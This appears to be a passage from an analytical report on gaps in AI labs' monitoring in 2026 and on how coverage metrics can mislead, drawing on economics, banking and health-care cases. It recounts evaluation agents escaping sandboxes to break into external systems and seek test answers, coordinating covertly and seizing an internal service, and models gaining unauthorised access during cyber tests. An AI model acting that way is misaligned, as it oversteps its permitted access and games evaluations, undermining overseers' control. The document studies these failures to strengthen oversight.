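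Some of the overload led to delays instead. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to completion, and they received slightly more human comments. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The company kept up mostly by letting more changes skip human review.

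The flat revert rate is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Engineers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and people were reading less of the code. The number of changes also tripled, so a nearly constant revert rate still means many more reverts in total. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. They had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The defects that McIntosh and colleagues linked to undiscussed changes appeared in their data up to six months after a release. The heaviest use of AI at this company came in the study's final months, so the study may have ended before similar defects appeared.

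## What did AI companies' monitoring leave uncovered in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored the coding agents they use internally, but the largest gaps they disclosed were elsewhere and would not have lowered a coverage figure for internal coding. Some were in evaluations of new models, including evaluations that outside partners built, and one was on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Some of these gaps occurred where the companies had set up safeguards. Anthropic had switched off a control by mistake, and OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before its worst incident and let the work continue.

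### OpenAI's hacking tests

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests in a sandbox, an environment with no direct access to the internet, and turns off some safeguards so the results show the model's full abilities. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests reached the internet anyway. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks.

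OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This monitoring had focused on internal coding, not on research workloads, which include training and evaluations. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had reviewed tens of millions of records of coding work in five months and found no real cases at its highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests by staff. If the monitor caught most real problems, these results were good news about the coding agents, but they were not evidence about the evaluations.

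The missing surface is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's ordinary security tools did cover the research environment. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, one of them flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation and saw agents exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

A second alert came on July 5, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the same service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders then rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the agents' message exchange or what it meant. They stopped the evaluation only after a third alert on July 19. Hugging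 Face had already announced the break-in by then.

OpenAI now says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this claim after studying the incident closely and using what it learned to get better at finding this type of behaviour in old transcripts. Detecting an incident that OpenAI has already studied is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one, and it doesn't show how many false alerts would have competed for the team's attention. An extra page might not have helped much either, since the June 27 alert gave OpenAI two weeks' warning and the evaluation kept running.

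A new response rule makes the claim more believable. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on June 27, which was to let the evaluation continue. In the formula for risk reduction, the rule should raise s, the share of detections that someone acts on in time, while the wider monitoring raises c. However, unresolved false alerts will now interrupt research, which gives busy teams a reason to declare alerts false too quickly.

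Trouble was also unevenly spread across the evaluation's tasks. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked. If OpenAI had monitored a random sample of the transcripts, most of its reading would have been about tasks where little was wrong.

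The evaluation agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI's customers get. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product could make agents less than 1% as likely to compromise infrastructure as they were in the plainer evaluation set-up. If OpenAI's internal coding agents run with similar protections, the company had concentrated its monitors where agents were already least likely to misbehave.

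### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

AI companies pay people to converse with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. About 50,000 people had access to models through Anthropic's platforms for this work, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not act on any of the 133 million exchanges from this work. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August in its *Risk Report* (2026).

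Outside vendors vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says many vendors' screening was too weak to keep out even people seeking to make known types of weapons, a less demanding threat than people trying to invent new ones.

A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. If a firm calculated coverage by dividing the exchanges its classifiers checked by the exchanges they logged, all 133 million exchanges would be missing from both numbers, and the result could be 100%. Anthropic had not counted the platforms as a risk surface in its February 2026 risk report, so the gap could not be noticed there either.

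Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the eleven months. The results narrowed down as follows:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

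The review is fairly reassuring about widespread misuse but less so about isolated cases. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Real misuse is also hard to tell from red-teaming in a transcript, since the contractor's job is to ask for harmful things. Staff looked only at transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 missed.

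Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that similar gaps were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi agreed that this was the right concern, and added that such mistakes tend to last a long time and happen at great scale. The concern seems right, because although the 62 transcripts are evidence about only one gap, the eleven months Anthropic took to notice it suggest that others could also go unnoticed for a long time.

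An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. That is an excellent time-to-response, but it excludes the several weeks that the access had already been open.

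### Evaluations that a partner built

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected.

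A month later, Anthropic wrote that its work on containing and monitoring agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works reasonably well for estimating how often common problems occur, but poorly for catching rare ones. A firm that reviewed a random 5% of transcripts would have had about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of three incidents, if each were in a single transcript.

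Anthropic reviewed its evaluation transcripts because of another company's failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out that the review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. By Anthropic's account at the time, the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. "Ever" may be too strong, since sampling could eventually have turned one up with some luck.

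The search for incidents was itself incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic used AI agents to find these transcripts quickly, but the agents missed a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the oldest known case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

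The first scan's denominator was unreliable because it depended on a belief about which environments had internet access, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about that. Anthropic could have scanned all 141,000 transcripts perfectly and still missed the fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

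The scan found all four incidents, which is a modest check on its recall, since a scan that detected only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But the same partner built the evaluations that produced all four, so the incidents may have resembled one another, and Anthropic already knew about them when it broadened the search. The scan is good evidence that there were few other incidents of this type, and weaker evidence about harms that leave no trace of an internet connection.

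### What went wrong in each case

The failures were of different types, and coverage would have reacted to them differently.

| Failure | Type | Would a coverage figure have fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on coding, not research | Surface missing from the denominator | Not if the figure counted only coding |
| OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert | Alert without adequate response | No, because the control had detected the activity |
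| Anthropic's biological classifiers did not act on human feedback traffic | Control switched off | Not if the count came from the classifiers' logs |
| Anthropic's February risk report left out the human feedback platforms | Surface missing from the denominator | No |
| Anthropic's monitoring largely missed evaluations, especially third-party ones | Surface missing from the denominator | Only if the figure counted evaluations |

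Fixing one type of failure can leave another in place. If Anthropic had listed its human feedback platforms as a risk surface in February, it would still have needed to test the classifiers there to learn that they were off. If OpenAI had extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to evaluations in June without changing how staff respond to alerts, it might just have had more of them, like the one on June 27.

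Both companies also deliberately turned off safeguards in their cyber evaluations. This is easier to defend than turning off a control by accident, because a test with the safeguards on would measure the safeguards as well as the model. But it removes a control from agents whose tasks involve hacking. Monitoring matters more for these agents than for ones with every other protection in place, so a deliberate exemption is a reason to add monitoring.

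### What the companies monitor now

Both companies have since extended their monitoring well beyond coding. The table shows the monitoring described in OpenAI's technical report and the monitoring Anthropic had in place at the end of August.

| Surface | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Review after the fact, plus blocking controls or sandboxes for the most autonomous use |
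| Training | Chain-of-thought monitoring for frontier models | Real-time classifier in higher-risk environments, some of which remain paused |
| Own evaluations | Chain-of-thought monitoring for frontier models | Real-time classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment |
| Other internal agent use | Expanding, with the goal of covering all work that involves tools | Review after the fact for most of it |

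METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This is the only estimate outsiders have of the gaps in OpenAI's coverage. It describes the system as of July 21, so it may not reflect the later expansion.

The share of traffic that the monitors could not read was between 6% and 25%, so the high estimate is about four times the low one. METR could not narrow this range despite its unusually deep access to OpenAI's systems. The monitors also may not have read all the eligible traffic, and the percentages exclude traffic from models less powerful than GPT-5.5.

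Anthropic now relies partly on its partners to monitor third-party evaluations. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Partners can notice things that Anthropic doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model on August 4. Somebody still has to test whether the monitoring works, because a partner's commitment to monitor, like a completed checklist, doesn't show that it does.

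METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of the August risk report that describes Anthropic's internal monitoring. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it was not an independent test of the monitors. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

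### Did the companies start with what was easy?

Companies may have focused on coding because it was the easiest to monitor. Coding transcripts are plentiful, similar to one another and stored on the company's own systems, whereas monitoring a partner's evaluation requires the partner's cooperation. Economic models of effort predict this kind of pattern when the easy work is also the work that gets measured.

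The companies may have started monitoring where they thought the risk was greatest. Coding agents can change the software a company runs on, and Claude writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web. Evaluations, by contrast, ran in sandboxes that were supposed to contain anything that went wrong.

Internal coding is both easy to monitor and plausibly dangerous, so the decision to begin there could reflect either convenience or risk. The monitoring of evaluations is better evidence of which mattered more. Anthropic now says that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the July incidents, because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because they run many thousands of times. A company could have worked most of that out beforehand. If Anthropic was ranking surfaces by risk, it is odd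 that it monitored third-party evaluations, which were the hardest to reach, less than its other evaluations.

But difficulty doesn't explain the gap in Anthropic's own evaluations very well. Anthropic deployed a real-time classifier for them within about a month of disclosing the incidents. Engineers move faster after an embarrassing incident, but a control that takes a month to build should have been feasible in the spring. It seems more likely that the company trusted its sandboxes too much. Anthropic says the July 30 incidents showed that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI may have made the same mistake, since it too treated isolation as the main protection. On this reading, the companies did rank surfaces by risk but got the ranking wrong.

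The gap in coverage of the human feedback platforms fits neither explanation. Covering them should have been easy, because the classifiers already existed and ran on other traffic. It also would have served a large part of the classifiers' purpose, since the platforms gave strangers open-ended access to an unfiltered model. Nobody seems to have weighed ease against risk for these platforms.

These judgements were harder to make at the time than they look in hindsight. The harm may not have occurred where a sensible person would have expected it in January. If a coding agent had sabotaged a company's systems in July and the monitors had caught it, the same priorities would look wise.

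Benchmarks, the standard question sets companies use to compare models, are similarly uneven. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort questions from widely used benchmarks by the risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. A large share of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, but none tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

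Much of that imbalance probably exists because some tests are easier to write than others. Anyone can write a factual question with a known answer in a few minutes, while a test of whether a model evades oversight may need an elaborate simulated workplace. But most of the benchmarks weren't designed to cover the code's risks, and companies and government institutes run other tests that are not in these sets. The imbalance becomes a problem when a company offers its benchmark scores as evidence about all the risks in the code.

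### Evidence that would settle it

Incident reports can't show why a company chose to monitor one surface over another, but its internal records might. The most useful record would be a ranking of surfaces by expected harm that staff wrote before they decided what to monitor, along with estimates of what each surface would cost to cover. A ranking written after July would be nearly useless, because staff now know to put evaluations near the top.

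To tell whether a company prioritized risk or ease of monitoring, it helps to look at surfaces that were risky but hard to monitor, or safe but easy to monitor. Suppose staff had rated third-party evaluations as dangerous but hard to monitor, and some routine office use of agents as safe but easy to monitor. If the company covered the office use first, that would be good evidence that it prioritized ease. If it covered the evaluations while easier surfaces waited, it probably prioritized risk. If the staff's risk ranking instead put evaluations near the bottom, the company misjudged how dangerous they were.

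It would also help to know what each company did after it was monitoring most of its coding traffic. A team that kept working to raise coding coverage from 98% to 99% while almost none of its evaluation traffic was monitored was probably guided by the metric. Outsiders could see this from dated figures for each type of deployment, but not from a single company-wide percentage.

Anthropic's plans may produce some of this evidence. thezvi quotes its goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to analyse the logs. Anthropic is some way from that. If it ranked its unmonitored surfaces by risk and published the ranking before starting to cover them, outsiders could check whether it followed that order.

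## Why might a firm cover easy surfaces first?

A team that has to show rising coverage can raise the figure fastest by covering the easiest surfaces first, even if most of the danger is elsewhere. Economists model this problem as a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Cases from banking and health care suggest that the problem occurs in practice. But starting with the easy surfaces is sometimes the right decision, and there is little direct evidence of what happens inside AI companies.

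### Ten units of effort

Suppose a safety team has 10 units of effort, such as months of an engineer's time, to divide between two surfaces. Internal coding is easy to cover, and each unit of effort there adds 9 points of coverage and 2 points of risk reduction. Evaluations run by outside partners are hard to cover, and each unit there adds 1 point of coverage and 6 points of risk reduction.

| Units on the easy surface | Units on the hard surface | Coverage | Risk reduction |
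|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

A team that maximises coverage scores 90 and reduces risk by 20, while a team that maximises risk reduction scores 10 and reduces risk by 60. The first team can end up with its result without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Each unit it moved to the hard surface would lower its coverage by 8 points and reduce risk by a further 4, but its managers would see only the drop in coverage.

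### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics worried that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

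In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. A sensible worker puts each hour where it pays best, and an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing extra, so a bonus of any size draws all of the worker's effort to the measured task.

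Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so flat pay works better than it might seem. Up to that point, a worker on flat pay doesn't mind how the hours are divided between tasks and will follow the employer's wishes. The employer gets fewer hours than with a bonus but decides how they are used. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind uncertain pay.

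In the example above, covering the easy surface reduces some risk by itself, so whether a coverage bonus is better than flat pay depends on how much the team would work without the bonus. Suppose it would work 6 units on flat pay and 10 with the bonus. On flat pay, its manager can assign all 6 units to the hard surface, which reduces risk by 36. With the bonus, the team spends all 10 units on the easy surface, which reduces risk by 20. Flat pay is better if the team would work more than 3⅓ units without a bonus.

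Effort doesn't always move so freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for the general case. If the measure is exact, or the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay, it simplifies to

**best bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)**

where each value is per unit of effort, and the amount displaced is how much unmeasured work the team drops for each extra unit of measured work. With values of 2 and 6, the best bonus is 0.5 if each unit on the easy surface displaces a quarter of a unit on the hard one. It falls to zero if the displacement is a third. Beyond that, the firm would do better to discourage further work on the easy surface.

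The displacement can also be negative, meaning that work on the easy surface helps with the hard one. If engineers build a logging system for coding that makes evaluations easier to monitor, each unit on the easy surface might add a quarter of a unit on the hard one, and the best bonus would rise to 3.5. Whether a coverage target is harmful therefore depends largely on whether the easy work takes time from the hard work or prepares for it.

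Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the jobs. One worker takes the tasks that are easiest to measure and gets strong rewards, while another takes the rest for closer to flat pay. A firm could give one team a coverage target for coding and have a second team work on evaluations without a target. This would keep individuals from neglecting half of their job, but executives could still move money to the team with the rising coverage figure. An employer can also restrict the competing task directly, for instance by capping the hours a team can spend on coding.

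Holmstrom and Milgrom offer suggestive evidence. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically get no bonus for sales or profit. That fits the model, because managers with a sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a business they don't own. But Holmstrom and Milgrom were fitting a new theory to known facts, which is a weaker test than a prediction. The model is also about wages, so it applies to a safety team without a bonus only if coverage affects something else the team wants, such as promotion or a bigger budget.

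### How closely coverage follows risk

The economist George Baker added in 2002 that a measure's value as a basis for rewards depends on how closely it moves with the true goal when workers change what they do. One can picture each as an arrow. In the example, a unit of effort on each surface adds (9, 1) to coverage and (2, 6) to risk reduction. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

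(9 × 2 + 1 × 6) ÷ (√82 × √40) ≈ 0.42

In a simple version of the model, where work on each task gets steadily more tiring and uncertain pay doesn't matter, the best bonus can achieve a share of the possible net benefit equal to the square of this number. For coverage, that share is about 18%.

A rough estimate of risk does far better. Suppose staff misjudge the two surfaces and credit them with 4 and 5 points of risk reduction per unit instead of 2 and 6. The cosine between the estimated and true values is then 0.94, and a bonus based on these estimates could achieve 88% of the possible benefit. In the ten-unit example, the whole team would work on the hard surface, because the estimates only have to rank the surfaces correctly.

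Baker's point is about what happens when people act on the measure, so a correlation in past data is not enough. In the software experiments, for example, coverage predicted fault detection well across projects, but a tool that optimized only for coverage generated poor tests for the cockpit systems.

### Four ways to raise the figure

So far, the team's work on the easy surface has been useful, but coverage can also rise without any improvement in safety. Suppose a firm's agents produce 8,000 coding transcripts and 2,000 evaluation transcripts a week. A monitor reads 6,000 of the coding transcripts and nothing else, so coverage is 60%. The monitor's recall is also 60%.

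| Change | New coverage | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrowing the denominator:** the firm reports on coding alone | 75% | None |
| **Weighting by volume:** agents produce 10,000 more harmless coding transcripts, and the monitor reads them all | 80% | None |
| **Counting a control that isn't working:** engineers install the monitor for evaluations, but a wrong setting keeps it from running | 80% | None |
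| **Replacing a thorough check with a thin one:** the monitor reads only the last message of every transcript, and recall falls to 10% | 100% | Worse |

In the last row, if harm is spread evenly, the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor catches drops from 36% to 10%.

Some of these changes can happen without bad intent. The second doesn't even require a decision, since routine work may grow faster than everything else. An engineer who installs a monitor and doesn't notice the wrong setting has made an honest mistake, but a team under pressure to raise its coverage has little reason to look for such mistakes.

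### Controls for show

Firms may also adopt controls because outsiders expect them to. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures exist because society regards them as proper, and that organisations gain legitimacy and resources by having them. The structures may not suit the daily work, so organisations let actual practice differ from them, which sociologists call decoupling. A plausible example is the children's hospital where staff recorded surgical checklists as complete but skipped items.

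Decoupling and the two-task problem need different fixes. A firm can change a bonus that has drawn staff to the wrong surface, but if a monitoring programme exists mainly to satisfy regulators or customers, a different target may just produce different paperwork. The handbook chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* adds that organisations tend to become more alike as they adopt the same expected structures. Similar monitoring policies at several AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that their staff do similar things each day.

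### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. US banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the government, and large banks use automated rules to flag transactions for analysts to review. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), TD Bank's rules did not screen 92% of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. Those transactions carried 74% of the money, or about $18.3 trillion. Coverage was therefore 8% by number of transactions and 26% by value.

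The gap included most checks and all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that US banks use for wages and bills. Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024), a law firm's commentary, notes that the bank had deemed domestic ACH transfers low risk, which could have justified monitoring something else first. In 2012, however, the bank itself raised the rating to medium, largely because nobody was monitoring these transfers. Staff proposed rules for them, but an executive rejected the proposal.

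The bank also had a control that could hardly ever work. In 2017, it introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and for almost three years it screened no Zelle payments. In August 2020, it added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but a personal customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days. In 2021, executives told the bank's regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. Counting Zelle as covered would have raised the bank's coverage but barely changed its recall.

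Cost explains much of this. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year, and two heads of the anti-money-laundering programme praised themselves in their self-assessments for managing it. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes a pay system that discouraged the compliance chief from spending what the law required. (The bank admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

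In the two-task model, controlling costs was the measured task and catching criminals the unmeasured one. Alerts cost money to review, and the Justice Department found that the bank made few changes to its rules, almost all of which intentionally reduced the number of alerts. The bank removed at least nine rules. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of the programme responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor", which would have cleared the backlog faster by making each check less thorough.

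There are signs of decoupling too. Prosecutors acknowledged that parts of the programme, including its qualified officer and written policies, looked adequate on paper. The bank also produced regular reports on which customers handled the most cash. In 2020, the reports listed a supposed clothing company that moved $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst had highlighted the company, but according to FinCEN, the compliance chief's only comment was to ask for less frequent reports.

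All this is good evidence that a firm trying to cut a cost it measures can neglect safety it doesn't measure. But the pressure at TD Bank was to save money, so the case doesn't show that coverage targets mislead firms. A coverage figure that counted every transaction might even have helped, since a board would have found 8% coverage hard to ignore.

But that figure would not have revealed every serious gap. The largest of three money-laundering networks moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash that its leader brought to branches. In 2011, the bank switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. The network's leader had tried many banks and told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive policies. Criminals can presumably choose between the surfaces of a single bank in the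 same way.

### Penalties for missed reports

TD Bank's staff raised too few alerts, but other incentives lead banks to raise too many. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a government that relies on banks to report suspicious transfers. The government fines banks for laundering they fail to report, but not for reporting innocent customers.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its judgement of each transfer is right 80% of the time.

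| The bank's judgement | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Not suspicious | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, investigators know where to look. But the bank can also be fined for failing to report laundering among the other 740. Suppose each report costs the bank $50, and investigators uncover half of the laundering it doesn't report. An apparently innocent transfer has a 2.7% chance of being laundering, so not reporting it carries an expected penalty of 2.7% × 50% of the fine. Once the fine exceeds about $3,700, reporting is cheaper, and the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. One in ten of the reports then involves laundering, the same rate the government already knew for the transfers as a whole.

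In Takáts's model, as the fine rises, prosecutions increase at first and then fall back to the level they would have with no fines. The remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of a report, so the bank would stay selective until the fine reached about $7,400.

The two cases differ in who pays for the review. TD Bank's own analysts had to review its alerts, so the bank saved money by raising fewer of them. In the model, the government reads the reports, so an extra false report costs the bank only the filing. A monitoring team at an AI company could face either incentive. If managers blame the team only for incidents it misses, and another team reviews its flags, it has good reason to flag nearly everything.

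US data fit the model fairly well. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But many other things changed in those years, including what prosecutors worked on after the September 2001 attacks, so the data can't show that excessive reports caused the decline.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) concluded that suspicious transaction reports had become more numerous and less informative in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to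 report, which may give the bank a reason to choose well that fines for missed cases alone do not.

### Waiting times in England

English health care provides a better test of what happens when managers chase a published figure. From 2001, the government publicly rated each National Health Service organisation, or trust, with up to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected evidence on the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

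The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries had the same kind of health service but no star ratings, which is fairly strong evidence that the targets had an effect.

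Some ambulance trusts and hospitals changed their figures to meet targets. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to meet the limit. Trusts also had discretion over which calls counted, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to more than 50%. Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which is close to a firm counting a safety control that doesn't exist.

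A hospital eye clinic is a clear example of the two-task problem. Its waiting-time target covered new patients but not follow-up appointments, so the hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Patient surveys offer a partial check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department. Only 77% of patients said so, but that was up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had no target to meet, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

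Bevan and Hood also suggest that gaming can spread, because honest managers see others get better ratings by adjusting their data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures, so most apparently had not, at least in ways an investigator could detect.

### When the easy surface should come first

The easy surface is often at least as dangerous as the harder ones, although the ten-unit example assumes it is less so. If harm is roughly proportional to the amount of work agents do, the largest surface carries the most risk, and a team that maximises coverage will rightly start there. Early work on an easy surface can also be worth the effort because it produces tools and trained staff for the harder ones, which is the case of negative displacement in the formula for the best bonus.

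Executives may also fund a safety team more readily if it promises 100% coverage than if it promises an uncertain reduction in an unobserved risk. Suppose the coverage target doubles the team's effort to 20 units, and each surface can absorb 10. The team covers the easy surface first, then the hard one, and ends with 100% coverage and a risk reduction of 80. A smaller team with perfect priorities could achieve a risk reduction of only 60.

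This argument holds only if the money lasts. With 15 units, the team would reach 95% coverage but reduce risk by only 50 points. A firm that declared success at 90% would have achieved only 20 of the 80 points of risk reduction, because the last 10 points of coverage account for the other 60. The English targets had a similar weakness, because a trust gained little by going beyond the required percentage.

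It is hard to say how often AI companies have this problem. The monitoring gaps that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 partly fit the theory, but misplaced trust in sandboxes explains some of them at least as well. Prosecutors could read TD Bank's budgets, self-assessments and chat messages, but the public has no comparable records of what AI companies reward or why their safety teams chose one surface over another. Many people on those teams also care about preventing harm for its own sake. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such people do useful work without a bonus, so a badly chosen coverage target may do more harm by drawing them away from hard problems they would have worked on anyway.

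## How can a firm measure what its controls miss?

A firm can estimate the harms its controls missed, though it can't count them. It can compare its logs with other records, send test inputs through each surface, plant harmful examples, read samples of what the controls let through, and compare independent reviews. These methods fail in different ways, so a firm learns more from using several than from perfecting one.

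### Checking the denominator against another record

Firms often calculate coverage entirely from the monitoring system's own logs, so activity that never reached those logs is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. To find it, they need a record kept for another purpose, such as computing bills or server access logs.

Suppose a firm's logs list 400 billion tokens of agent activity in a month, and its monitor read 380 billion of them. Coverage is 95%. But the computing bill is for 500 billion tokens, and measured against the bill, coverage is 76%. If the bill is broken down by account, staff can see who used the 100 billion tokens missing from the logs.

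*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of such gaps in AI companies' records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because their environments had reset or shut down early. OpenAI had also reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, while METR later estimated 6% to 25%. Much of that difference probably arises because the two percentages have different denominators.

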